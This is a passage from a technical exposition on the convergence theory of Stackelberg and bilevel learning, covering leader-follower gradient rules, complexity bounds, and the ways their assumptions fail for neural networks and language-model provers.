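Suppose the players are at a resting point of a zero-sum game and only the follower moves, by a small amount δ. The leader's partial gradient changes by −Cᵀδ, where C is the cross-derivative of the follower's loss. The response term, −CᵀH⁻¹ ∂L₁/∂φ, changes as well, because the slope ∂L₁/∂φ was zero and is now −Hδ. Multiplying out gives a change of +Cᵀδ, which cancels the change in the partial gradient exactly. To first order, then, the leader's total gradient doesn't depend on where the follower is. The derivatives of the two players' gradients form this block matrix:

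| | with respect to θ | with respect to φ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's total gradient | S | 0 |
| Follower's gradient | C | H |

The zero makes the matrix block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of its diagonal blocks. If the follower's learning rate is τ times the leader's, the eigenvalues that govern training are those of S/τ and H. Both are symmetric, so the eigenvalues are real and the players do not circle. Under simultaneous gradient descent, the top-right block is −Cᵀ instead of zero, so the two off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs, which causes the rotation.

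The same structure determines which points are stable. The players approach a resting point when all the eigenvalues of S and H are positive, and these are the last two conditions in the definition of a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues prove that, if the follower's learning rate is small enough to avoid overshooting, a point is locally stable under the rule if and only if it is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

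They also give a rate. Let α be the smallest eigenvalue of H and S/τ, and let β be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian of f in both players' parameters together. Near the equilibrium the distance shrinks by a factor of at least

1 − α²/(2β²)

per step. In the two-variable game H = 1 and S = 3, so α = 1 for any τ up to 3. The full Hessian has rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1) and eigenvalues 1 and −3, so β = 3. The factor is 1 − 1/18, or about 0.944. Reducing the distance a thousandfold takes at most 18 × ln 1000 steps, which rounds up to 125. Because the game is quadratic, the guarantee holds from every starting point here, though in general it holds only inside a ball whose radius shrinks as the second derivatives vary more quickly.

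The bound can be very loose. With a learning rate of 1/3 for the leader and 1 for the follower, the first step takes x to 0 and the second takes y to 0, so the rule reaches the equilibrium in two steps, while the bound is 125. The bound's dependence on α is more informative. If the follower's loss had another direction with curvature 0.01 and β stayed at 3, the bound would rise to about 1.2 million steps. A slow leader also weakens the guarantee, since α depends on the eigenvalues of S divided by τ.

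The players might also come to rest at a saddle point, which attracts them from some directions and repels them in others. Fiez and colleagues prove that the set of starting points from which the rule converges to a saddle has measure zero, provided that the combined gradient changes at a bounded rate everywhere and the follower's learning rate is below the inverse of that bound. In a zero-sum game the eigenvalues are real, so a non-degenerate resting point can only be stable, unstable or a saddle. Apart from a negligible set of starting points, if the rule converges, it converges to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. This result is global in the sense that it covers all starting points, but it does not guarantee convergence, and the parameters could still wander or cycle far from any equilibrium.

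### What is lost in general-sum games

In a general-sum game, the leader's second derivatives are not the negatives of the follower's, so the two changes in the leader's gradient no longer cancel. The top-right block is then usually nonzero, so the eigenvalues can be complex and their signs no longer match the conditions for an equilibrium.

Fiez and colleagues still prove local convergence to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, but under an extra condition. Let J be the matrix of derivatives with the leader's row divided by τ. Its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, must be positive definite. If the smallest eigenvalue of this symmetric part is *m* and the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ is β, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at a rate of (1 − *m*²/(2β))^(1/2) per step.

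The general-sum variant of the two-variable game, in which the leader minimises f + y, shows how much weaker this theorem is than the zero-sum one. The added y shifts the equilibrium to x = −2/3 but leaves every second derivative unchanged, so the implicit rule moves in the same way around the new point. With τ = 2, the zero-sum theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction in 125 steps, while the general-sum theorem guarantees it in about 1,990. When τ is 3 or more, the symmetric part of J is not positive definite, so the general-sum theorem does not apply, although the eigenvalues, 3/τ and 1, are positive and the rule still converges.

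The rule can also converge to the wrong kind of point, a criticism made by Wang and colleagues. Suppose the leader minimises 3x²/2 − 2y² and the follower minimises −(y − x)²/2. The follower's gradient is zero on the line y = x, but this is its worst reply. The implicit rule still treats the line as the best response and gives the leader the gradient 3x − 4y. If the follower learns twice as fast as the leader and the steps are small, the motion near the origin has eigenvalues −0.5 ± 1.32i, so both players spiral in to a point that maximises the follower's loss and also the leader's loss along the line. The origin becomes unstable once the follower is more than three times as fast. No zero-sum game has a stable point of this kind, because a negative eigenvalue of H always makes the point unstable in such games.

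The saddle-avoidance theorem carries over to general-sum games, but it is less useful there because training can avoid saddles and still converge to a point that isn't an equilibrium.

### Noisy gradients and a slower leader

These results assume exact gradients, but neural networks train on gradients estimated from samples of data. To handle this, Fiez and colleagues use the theory of stochastic approximation, which studies updates whose noise averages out over time. Each player's learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the parameters can move any distance, while the squares of the rates must add up to a finite number, so that the total effect of the noise stays bounded. The ratio of the leader's learning rate to the follower's must also go to zero. For example, the leader could use 1/*k* at step *k* and the follower 1/*k*^0.6. At the millionth step, the follower's learning rate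 would be about 250 times the leader's.

The growing gap lets the proof treat the two players separately. The leader hardly moves over a short stretch of training, so the follower approaches its best response as if the leader were fixed. Over longer stretches, the follower stays close to its best response, so the leader is in effect descending L₁(θ, φ*(θ)). If each of these simpler processes has a stable resting point near a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, and H is invertible throughout the region, the parameters converge to the equilibrium with probability 1. The theorem is local and covers general-sum games. Fiez and colleagues also give a global version, but it assumes that the idealised, noise-free dynamics converge from everywhere.

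With noise, the rule still almost surely avoids saddle points, provided that the noise has some effect in every direction, because random pushes then knock the parameters off any path leading into one. None of these theorems bounds the time needed. Fiez and colleagues' 2019 paper adds a finite-time result for general-sum games, showing that the rule, when started near a stable equilibrium, reaches a neighbourhood of it with high probability.

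Two of the assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Developers seldom let the ratio of the learning rates go to zero. The theorems also require unbiased estimates of the total gradient, and inverting a noisy estimate of the Hessian gives a biased estimate of its inverse.

### The matching theorem for Follow-the-Ridge

Wang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learning rate, every strictly stable resting point of Follow-the-Ridge is a local minimax point, the zero-sum form of a local Stackelberg equilibrium, and that every local minimax point is a stable resting point. They assume that f is twice differentiable everywhere and three times differentiable at its critical points, and that H is invertible. The theorem only describes behavior near the resting points.

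The proof changes coordinates, replacing the follower's position φ with its offset from the ridge of best responses, φ − φ*(θ). The rule's correction to the follower's step makes this offset shrink, to first order, independently of the leader's moves, as in the two-variable game. In the new coordinates the matrix is again block-triangular, with S and H on the diagonal. Changing coordinates doesn't alter eigenvalues, so the original matrix has the eigenvalues of S and H, which are real and have the right signs exactly at equilibria.

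This argument does not depend on the zero-sum assumption. If the leader follows its total gradient and the follower's correction is based on that step, the distance from the ridge still shrinks independently. Wang and colleagues therefore prove the same exact correspondence for general-sum games. Fiez and colleagues' rule has no such correspondence there, so its convergence guarantee is weaker. In the example where the implicit rule spirals into the worst point for both players, S = −1 and H = −1, so Follow-the-Ridge moves away from the origin at every speed ratio.

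The rates are similar to those for the implicit rule. Let κ be β/α, where α is now the smallest eigenvalue of either H or S. The distance shrinks by a fraction of order 1/κ² per step, or of order 1/κ with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Momentum helps because the eigenvalues are real. Plain descent has complex eigenvalues, and researchers have found negative momentum more useful for it, though with less acceleration. With β = 3 and a follower whose flattest direction has curvature 0.01, κ is 300, so momentum cuts the number of steps needed for each constant-factor reduction in distance from the order of 90,000 to the order of 300.

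### How much faster the follower must be

Plain gradient descent doesn't have the triangular structure, and its stable points need not be equilibria. In zero-sum games, a Nash equilibrium that satisfies strict second-order conditions is stable at any learning-rate ratio τ. Other Stackelberg equilibria may need a faster follower to be stable, and some points that are not equilibria attract the players when the follower is too slow. Wang and colleagues give the example f = 3x² + 4xy + y², which the leader minimises over x and the follower maximises over y. The origin is not an equilibrium, because y = 0 minimises f when x = 0, but the players converge to it when their learning rates are equal. The origin repels them only when τ > 3.

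Jin and colleagues prove that, as τ goes to infinity, the stable points of plain descent coincide with the strict local minimax points, except possibly for degenerate points where the follower's Hessian is not invertible. They also prove that for any fixed ratio τ, some function has a local minimax point that plain descent does not converge to, and some function has a stable point that is not a local minimax point.

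Fiez and Ratliff reach a seemingly more favourable conclusion. A non-degenerate resting point of a zero-sum game is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if it has a finite threshold τ* above which it is always stable. A stable point that is not such an equilibrium has its own finite threshold, above which it is always unstable.

The two sets of results are consistent because Jin and colleagues fix the ratio before choosing the game, while Fiez and Ratliff fix the game first. For example, the function −*c*x²/2 + *b*xy − y²/2 has a Stackelberg equilibrium at the origin whenever *b*² > *c*, and plain descent converges there only if τ > *c*. A finite ratio is therefore enough for each *c*, but no single ratio works for all *c*.

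To prove that the threshold exists, Fiez and Ratliff follow the eigenvalues as τ changes. Stability can change only when an eigenvalue crosses the imaginary axis, so they construct a polynomial in τ that is zero where this happens. Its largest positive root is τ*. In a two-variable game, this only requires finding where the trace is zero. For two networks with a thousand parameters each, it requires computing the eigenvalues of a matrix with a million rows and knowing where the equilibrium is. The theorem is a good reason to expect a faster follower to help, but it gives no practical way to choose the ratio.

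Fiez and Ratliff extend the result to noisy gradients. They also prove that generative adversarial networks converge locally at every positive τ, under common assumptions, including that the generator can reproduce the data. These results are all local and apply only to zero-sum games.

### Why LOLA misses fixed points

Letcher and colleagues study LOLA when every player uses it. They judge such learning rules by the game's fixed points, where each player's partial gradient is zero. They call a fixed point stable if the matrix of derivatives of these gradients is positive semi-definite there.

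LOLA's correction depends on ∂L₁/∂φ, the gradient of player 1's loss with respect to the other player's parameters. At a fixed point of simultaneous gradient descent, each player's gradient with respect to its own parameters is zero, but ∂L₁/∂φ may not be. The correction can then be nonzero, in which case LOLA moves away from the point.

Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with two people who face opposite ways on a tandem bicycle and pedal with forces x and y. To move together they need x ≈ −y, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

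L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The stable fixed points are all the pairs with x + y = 1, where the two losses add up to zero. If both players use LOLA with a look-ahead rate of η, they can settle only where

x + y = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η)

which is 4/3 at η = 0.1. (Letcher and colleagues' version of LOLA keeps the anticipation term that the original leaves out.) The losses then add up to 8/9, so on average each player loses 4/9. Each pushes harder in the expectation that the other will give way, and neither does.

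The outcome is different if only one rider anticipates the other's response. A follower that minimises L₂ plays y = 1 − x, which leaves the leader with a loss of 1 − 2x. The leader can lower this loss without limit by increasing x, so the game has no Stackelberg equilibrium. LOLA therefore fails to settle at x + y = 1 for two reasons. A single leader is right to leave such a point, given how the follower responds. When both players lead, each acts on a false prediction about the other.

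Each LOLA agent wrongly models the other as an ordinary gradient learner, but this error does not fully explain why LOLA can fail to preserve stable fixed points. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) defines pairs of update rules that predict each other correctly and proves that even these do not preserve stable fixed points in general.

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, multiplies the part of the correction that shapes the other player's learning by a factor *p* between 0 and 1. Setting *p* = 1 gives LOLA, and *p* = 0 gives LookAhead, an older rule in which each player anticipates the other's next step but does not try to influence it. Two tests set *p* at each step. The first lowers *p* whenever the full correction would point against LookAhead's direction. The second sets *p* to the squared size of the combined gradient once that gradient is small, so the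 shaping vanishes as the players approach a fixed point.

Letcher and colleagues prove that, with small enough learning rates, the rule converges locally to stable fixed points where the matrix of derivatives is invertible, converges only to fixed points, and almost surely avoids nearby strict saddles. These results hold for general-sum games with any number of players. The convergence theorem doesn't cover the tandem game, whose matrix is not invertible, but the rule reached the right points in their 300 runs of that game.

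Keeping the fixed points does not always help when training with a designated leader. In the game where the leader minimises f + y, the Stackelberg equilibrium at x = −2/3 is not a fixed point, so Stable Opponent Shaping cannot converge to it. The rule is designed for players of equal standing, and under it the leader loses its advantage near a fixed point.

### Global rates when the follower's loss is strongly convex

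Global guarantees usually require control over the follower's best response everywhere. In zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues obtain one by assuming an oracle that, at each step, returns a follower strategy whose payoff is within a tolerance of the maximum. The leader follows only its partial gradient. The leader's worst-case loss can have kinks, so the guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed version of it. After T steps, the expected squared gradient of this smoothed loss is of order 1/√T plus an error proportional to the tolerance. Halving the gradient therefore takes about 16 times as many steps. The follower's loss need not be convex, but the oracle must still minimize it to within the tolerance.

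Li and Han (2023), in *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower*, drop the assumption that the leader knows the follower's loss. Their leader estimates the response term by making small changes to its own action and observing approximate best responses. If L₁(θ, φ*(θ)) is strongly convex and smooth, the method converges at a linear rate, from any starting point, to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the error in the responses. The result also requires a condition they call bounded sensitivity, which limits the slope of the leader's loss in the follower's action to at most a constant times the total gradient. The total gradient is zero at the optimum, so this slope and the response term must also be zero there. The variant with f + y violates the condition because the slope at its equilibrium is 1. The theorem therefore excludes many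 of the general-sum games in which the response term changes where training ends up.

The literature on bilevel optimisation has the most developed global theory. Its standard setting lets the leader's loss be nonconvex but requires the follower's to be strongly convex, so each θ has exactly one best response and the total gradient exists everywhere. The algorithms search for an ε-stationary point, where the norm of the total gradient is at most ε. Such a point need not be an equilibrium, since it can be a saddle. Researchers count the gradients or Hessian-vector products that an algorithm must compute to find an ε-stationary point. The counts depend on ε and on the follower's condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature that the assumptions allow.

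Chen, Ji and Zhang (2025), in *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization*, collect the best known methods and prove new lower bounds on the number of steps that any algorithm of a given type needs in the worst case. Gu, Wu and Yang (2026), in *An Ω(κ_y⁸ε⁻⁶) Lower Bound for Stochastic NC-SC Bilevel Optimization with First-order Oracles*, prove a higher lower bound for algorithms that use noisy gradients without Hessian products. The table gives the results without constants or logarithms.

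| Problem | Lower bound | Best known method | Both at κ = 100, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, exact gradients | κ^½ ε⁻² | κ^½ ε⁻² | 10⁵ |
| General-sum, exact gradients | κ^(5/2) ε⁻² | κ^(7/2) ε⁻² | 10⁹ to 10¹¹ |
| General-sum, noisy, with Hessian products | κ⁴ ε⁻⁴ | κ⁹ ε⁻⁴ | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ |
| General-sum, noisy, gradients only | κ⁸ ε⁻⁶ | κ¹¹ ε⁻⁶ | 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ |

(For the general-sum methods, κ is a somewhat larger condition number that also reflects how fast the follower's Hessian changes and how steep the leader's loss is.)

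The lower bound for exact gradients is larger than the zero-sum one by a factor of κ². Chen and colleagues describe this as the first proof that general-sum leader problems are harder than zero-sum ones in their dependence on κ. The new bound improves on the κ^(3/2) ε⁻² bound in *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2025). Existing methods match the new bound up to logarithmic factors when the follower's loss is quadratic, but a gap of a factor of κ remains for other strongly convex losses.

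Noise makes the problem much harder for methods that use only gradients. These methods typically replace the leader's problem with a penalised one, in which leader and follower together minimise

L₁(θ, φ) + λ [L₂(θ, φ) − L₂(θ, φ*(θ))]

for a large λ. The penalty holds φ close to φ*(θ), but the leader's loss still pulls it away by about −H⁻¹(∂L₁/∂φ)/λ. This displacement changes the slope of L₂ in θ by Cᵀ times the same amount. Multiplying by λ recovers −CᵀH⁻¹ ∂L₁/∂φ, the response term, without any second derivatives. Accuracy requires λ to be of order 1/ε, however, and λ multiplies the noise in the gradients as well. Its variance grows by a factor of 1/ε², which accounts for the difference between ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻⁶. Gu and colleagues' bound shows that no cleverer use of noisy gradients alone can remove this penalty.

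The figures in the last column are worst cases. Chen and colleagues build their hard problems from long chains of variables that an algorithm can only work through gradually, and ordinary training problems may be far easier. Even so, a guarantee of 10³⁴ gradient evaluations has no practical value, so the noisy-gradient theorems give little assurance about a real training run.

The best of these gradient-only methods also retrain the follower in an inner loop before each leader step. Gu, Wu and Yang's *SGHA* (2026) avoids the inner loop by updating all its variables once per iteration and approximating the Hessian products with differences between gradients. It keeps the best dependence on ε, but the power of κ rises from 7/2 to 5 with exact gradients and from 11 to 17 with noisy ones.

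## Where the assumptions of the proofs fail

The convergence theorems require the follower's best response to be unique near the equilibrium and its Hessian H to be invertible. Both conditions fail in the game f(x, y) = xy, where the leader minimises over x and the follower maximises over y. The follower's loss, -xy, is linear in y, so H is zero, which leaves the implicit formula undefined, and there is no unique best response. When x is positive, increasing y always lowers the loss, so no best response exists, and when x is zero, every y is equally good.

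### Adding curvature to the follower's loss

Fiez and colleagues add a small penalty, ηy²/2, to the follower's loss. The second derivative H of that loss in y then equals η, the best response is y = x/η, and the leader's total gradient is y + x/η. With equal learning rates, the Jacobian of the implicit rule has trace T = −(η + 1/η) and determinant D = 2. At η = 0.1 its eigenvalues are −0.20 and −9.90, so the players settle at (0, 0) instead of spiraling outward as they do under simultaneous descent.

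A smaller penalty η makes training slower. The leader overshoots unless its learning rate is below about 2η, and the slower eigenvalue is only about 2η. If both players use a learning rate equal to η, the distance to the equilibrium halves every 34 steps at η = 0.1 and about every 3,500 steps at η = 0.01. A follower with a learning rate near 1/(2η) would avoid the slowdown, but a network that also has steep directions can't use a rate that high.

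The penalty can also change where the players settle. In f = x(y − 1), the Nash equilibrium is x = 0, y = 1. With the penalty, the leader's loss along the best response is x²/η − x, which is lowest at x = η/2, where y = 1/2. As η shrinks, x goes to zero but y stays at 1/2. The point (0, 1/2) is a Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game, because any y is a best response to x = 0, but it isn't the Nash equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues justify the penalty by their theorem that a small smooth change to the losses barely moves a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, but a game without curvature has no such equilibrium. The problem doesn't arise in their demonstration, a GAN that learns a covariance matrix, because the discriminator's equilibrium parameters are zero, where the penalty is smallest.

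One can instead leave the follower's loss unchanged and damp only the leader's gradient, replacing H⁻¹ with (H + εI)⁻¹. In the game x(y − 1), the leader's gradient becomes y − 1 + x/ε, and the players rest at (0, 1) for every ε. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) shows that damping is equivalent to assuming that the follower is penalized for moving away from its current solution. The leader's gradient then largely omits the follower's response in directions where the curvature is well below ε. Truncating the series for H⁻¹ has nearly the same effect. In a direction of curvature 0.01, a damping of 0.5 keeps about 2% of the response, as twenty unrolled steps did.

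Damping shifts the point where training settles when the game is not zero-sum. In the earlier game where the leader minimises −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 + y, a damping of 0.5 scales the response term to two-thirds of its full value, and the leader settles at x = −0.44 instead of −0.67.

### Many equally good followers

A neural network with more parameters than training examples typically has a continuous surface of solutions in parameter space, all with the same loss. Moving along the surface doesn't change the loss, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues and no inverse.

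Suppose a follower with weights w₁ and w₂ gives an example with features u₁ and u₂ the score u₁w₁ + u₂w₂. The leader supplies a single training example, and the follower learns to score it 1 by minimizing (u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ − 1)²/2. The leader's loss is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². If the leader supplies the example (0, 1), the follower must set w₂ = 1, but w₁ can be anything.

The older literature on bilevel optimisation has two conventions for such ties. Under the optimistic convention, the follower plays the best response that gives the leader the lowest loss, and under the pessimistic one, the best response that gives the highest. Vicol and colleagues point out that the usual training algorithms are designed for neither. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, so the outcome depends on where the follower starts. After each leader update, a cold start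 retrains the follower from its initial weights, while a warm start continues from its current weights.

| How the tie is settled, if the leader supplies (0, 1) | Follower's weights | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Pessimistic | (w₁, 1), with w₁ arbitrarily far from 1 | unbounded |
| Cold start from (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Warm start, after the leader supplied (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |

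The warm-started follower has learned from both examples, although the leader's current choice contains only one. If a fresh follower were trained on that final example alone, the leader's loss would go back to 1.

Vicol and colleagues found the same effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their leader designed one synthetic image and a label that spread probability over the ten digits. The follower was a small classifier trained on that image, and the leader's loss was the classifier's error on 10,000 real images. The classifier reached 90.8% accuracy with warm starts and 30.7% with cold starts. A new classifier trained from scratch on the warm-start run's final image reached 12.9%, little better than guessing. With warm starts the label kept changing during training, so the classifier was trained on all ten digits in turn. With ten synthetic images, accuracy was 97.5% with warm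 starts, 89.1% with cold starts and 17.1% for the new classifier.

The followers were linear models and small networks, because each cold start takes 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, so the gap may differ in size for large models. Vicol and colleagues also cite an earlier study of hyperparameter tuning in which retraining from scratch did better than the jointly trained model, and they suggest that the choice of hyperparameters may explain the difference. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) considers a case they left out, in which the follower starts from scratch each time but gets only a fixed number of steps.

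Ties also leave the response itself undefined, because adding movement along a flat direction to any matrix J that solves HJ = −C gives another solution. The usual choice, which uses the pseudoinverse of H, assumes no movement along flat directions. This is harmless if the leader's loss doesn't slope in those directions, as at the weights (1, 1). At the cold-start weights (0, 1), the leader's loss has slope −2 in w₁, but the pseudoinverse formula gives a total gradient of zero, so the leader stops. Yet if the leader changed its example from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), a restarted follower would settle at about (0.10, 0.99), and the leader's loss would fall from 1 to 0.81.

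### Jumps and infinite slopes

Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, discuss an example from 1987 in which the leader's objective is discontinuous. The example can naturally be read as a prover choosing between two answers. Let y be the probability that the prover writes the second answer, and let x be how much lower the verifier scores that answer. The prover minimises xy with y between 0 and 1, and the verifier, as leader, minimises x² + y². The prover never writes the second answer when x is positive and always writes it when x is negative, so the leader's objective is x² for positive x and x² + 1 for negative x. Its slope is 2x on both sides of zero, so the gradient contains no information about the jump.

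Under the optimistic convention, the leader's best choice is x = 0, with a loss of 0. Under the pessimistic convention, the loss at x = 0 is 1. The leader can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0 with small positive x but can never reach 0, so no best choice exists.

Even a unique best response may not be differentiable if the Hessian is singular. Suppose the follower's loss is φ⁴/4 − θφ. Its only minimum is at the cube root of θ, where the Hessian H = 3φ² is zero when θ is zero. The response has infinite slope there, and moving θ from 0 to 0.001 moves φ from 0 to 0.1. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) studies losses of this type, which may grow more slowly than a quadratic around their minimum. These losses lie between strongly convex losses, where the leader's gradient exists, and merely convex ones, where the leader's objective can jump.

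### Hardness results

Smooth losses guarantee almost nothing about the leader's problem. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove that essentially any function that takes the lower value wherever it jumps is the leader's objective for some pair of infinitely smooth losses, even if the follower has a single parameter. If both losses are polynomials and each follower parameter lies in an interval, the problem is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which puts it one level above NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, but to check a proposed choice by the leader, it would also have to show that the follower has no better reply, which may itself be intractable.

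Chen, Xu and Zhang prove a hardness result for a far simpler follower, whose loss is strictly convex and does not depend on the leader, and whose best response is unique. The follower's parameters form a chain in which each is pulled towards its neighbours, and only the first is pulled towards a target. All of them start at zero, and each gradient step can move at most one more parameter away from zero. Of these parameters, only the second half affect the leader's loss. With 100 leader steps and 20 follower steps for each, the second half of a 4,000-parameter chain never moves. The leader's computed gradient is therefore zero at every step, and the leader stays at x = 0, although its true objective, (x + 1)²/2, is lowest at x = −1. The result covers implicit differentiation, unrolling and the penalty methods that use only gradients.

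Both constructions are artificial, and neither implies that training a particular network is this hard. But they prove that smoothness or convexity alone is not enough for a general guarantee.

Another objection is to the problem itself. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) argues that assuming the follower finds the global optimum of a non-convex loss means assuming it has unlimited computing power. Replacing global optima with local ones is more realistic, but the leader still can't list all the local optima. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, weaken the goal instead. They look for a point where no local change improves the leader's loss substantially without worsening the follower's by more, and prove that a gradient method reaches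 one in polynomial time. But in their setting the leader has no parameters of its own and only selects among the follower's solutions, so there is no response term to compute.

### Conditions that restore guarantees

The most common substitute for strong convexity is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It requires that, for some fixed μ > 0,

(size of the gradient)² ≥ 2μ × (loss − lowest possible loss)

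everywhere. The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum, and gradient descent converges to one at a linear rate. The loss may be non-convex and have many minima. The follower with two weights satisfies the condition, with μ = u₁² + u₂².

*Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that, under the PL condition and smoothness, the set of best responses moves by at most a fixed multiple of the leader's step. The leader's objective then has no jumps, but it can still have kinks. In an example by Chen, Xu and Zhang, the follower's loss is y₂²/2, the leader's loss is xy₁, and the follower's parameters y₁ and y₂ both lie between 0 and 1. The follower's loss doesn't depend on y₁, so the optimistic choice is y₁ = 1 for negative x and y₁ = 0 for positive x. This makes the leader's objective the smaller of x and 0, which has no derivative at x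 = 0.

Chen, Xu and Zhang therefore adopt a stronger assumption from earlier work, that the combined loss σL₁ + L₂ satisfies the PL condition with the same μ for every small σ. The leader's gradient then exists, and a method that uses only gradients finds a nearly stationary point in about κ⁴ε⁻² steps with exact gradients or κ¹²ε⁻⁶ with noisy ones. At κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, these are about 10¹² and 10³⁶ steps, compared with 10¹¹ and 10³⁴ for the best known methods with strongly convex followers. *Adaptive Algorithms for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under PŁ Conditions* (2025) builds on the same assumption.

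The assumption is more restrictive than it looks. It implies that every best response lies within a distance proportional to σ of some minimiser of the combined loss, where the leader's loss is no higher than at the best response most favourable to the leader. Taking σ to zero shows that the leader's loss must be the same at every best response, so these theorems don't cover the follower with two weights.

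*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers ties that matter to the leader, under the optimistic convention. It assumes that the follower's minima form a single connected surface and that the follower's loss has positive curvature in every direction leaving it. It proves that the leader's objective is differentiable wherever the optimistic choice is unique, even with tied best responses, and that the pseudoinverse formula is correct there. At the most favourable point on the surface, the leader's loss has no slope along the surface, so the follower's movement in flat directions has no first-order effect.

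The leader's objective has kinks where the optimistic choice is not unique. Suppose the follower's minima form a circle of radius r and the leader's loss is θφ₁ + φ₂². The most favourable point for the leader is (−r, 0) when θ is positive and (r, 0) when θ is negative, so the leader's objective is −r|θ|. These kinks always point upwards, because the objective is the minimum of several smooth functions, so gradient descent moves away from them. Under the pessimistic convention they point downwards, and training can get stuck at one without the gradient becoming small.

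Masiha and colleagues' algorithm draws N nearly optimal followers at random, keeps the one that gives the leader the lowest loss, and differentiates there. Its expected squared error in finding the right follower includes a term that falls as N^(−1/k), where k is the dimension of the surface of optimal followers. Halving that term takes 2ᵏ times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many at k = 10, and k can be far larger for a large network.

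They also tested a variant that needs less computation, using it to weight data sources for fine-tuning language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It scored best on two mathematics benchmarks among the methods they compared. Because this variant avoids computing the full gradient, the result supports selecting a good follower more than it supports the formula. The optimistic convention also suits data weighting better than it suits a game, because the same developer controls both levels in data weighting, whereas a prover has no incentive to settle ties in the verifier's favour.

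Other recent theorems relax these assumptions less. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) drops strong convexity but keeps the follower's problem convex and requires a second-order condition near the solution. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) allows several followers but assumes that their game is strongly monotone, the multiplayer counterpart of strong convexity. This again gives a unique response and an invertible matrix.

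### Stable points that are not equilibria

In a general-sum game, the implicit rule can converge to the wrong kind of point even if the best response is unique and H is invertible. In the earlier example, the follower ended at its worst reply. If each player has one parameter, that is the only way this failure can happen. With more parameters, the follower can be at its true best response while the leader is at its own worst point.

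Let the leader control x₁ and x₂ and the follower control y, and write m = y + x₁ + x₂. The follower minimises m²/2, so H = 1 and its best response sets m = 0. The leader minimises

−2x₁² − x₂²/2 + (12x₁ − 6x₂)m

When the follower plays its best response, the last term is zero and the leader's loss is highest at the origin. The leader's total gradient is −4x₁ + 12m in x₁ and −x₂ − 6m in x₂. If the follower learns twice as fast as the leader and the steps are small, the eigenvalues at the origin are −2 and −0.5 ± 1.94i, so the players spiral into this maximum.

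The follower's lag holds them there. When x₁ increases, the follower falls behind, m becomes positive, and the 12m in the leader's gradient pushes x₁ back down. A faster follower lags less, and the origin becomes unstable once the follower is more than about 2.6 times as fast as the leader. Increasing the follower's speed after training has settled is an easy test. In this kind of game, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium is stable when the follower is fast enough, so a point that becomes unstable at such a speed is not one. Follow-the-Ridge avoids the problem by correcting for the lag directly.

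### A follower that is still learning

The implicit formula can be badly wrong far from a best response. Suppose the follower's loss is (φ² − 1)²/4 − θφ, with θ close to zero. It has minima near φ = 1 and φ = −1. At both, H is 2 and the minimum moves by 0.5 for each unit of θ. At φ = 0, where H = −1, the formula gives a response of −1, which has the wrong sign. At φ = 0.6 it gives 12.5, which is 25 times too large. Unrolling from φ = 0 at least gives a positive response, because it differentiates the steps the follower would take.

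In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026), the follower learns by reinforcement learning, and the leader's parameters set its rewards. The paper replaces the best response with whatever policy a given training algorithm returns, and defines the leader's objective as its expected loss against that policy. The follower's problem therefore need not have a unique solution, and the follower need not reach one.

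To get a gradient, they replace each reward with a biased coin flip that has the same average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 otherwise. The leader's parameters then affect the follower's training only through the coins' probabilities. The response term is the average, over training runs, of the leader's loss times the derivative of the log-probability of all the flips in the run. In effect, this is a policy gradient in which the sampled output is the follower's entire training record.

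The estimate is unbiased and needs neither a Hessian nor derivatives of the follower's updates. But the total number of samples grows as ε⁻⁸ when both players' errors must be at most ε, which is 10¹⁶ at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. The derivative has one term for every reward used in the run, so its variance tends to grow with the length of training.

### Which conditions a language model violates

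The proofs assume that the best response is unique and that H is invertible, but neither holds for the parameters of a prover trained by reinforcement learning. The attention layers of a language model multiply two weight matrices together, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every output unchanged. Each best response therefore belongs to a continuous family of equally good ones, and H is singular at all of them. Different texts can also earn the same reward, so the best response may not be unique in its outputs either.

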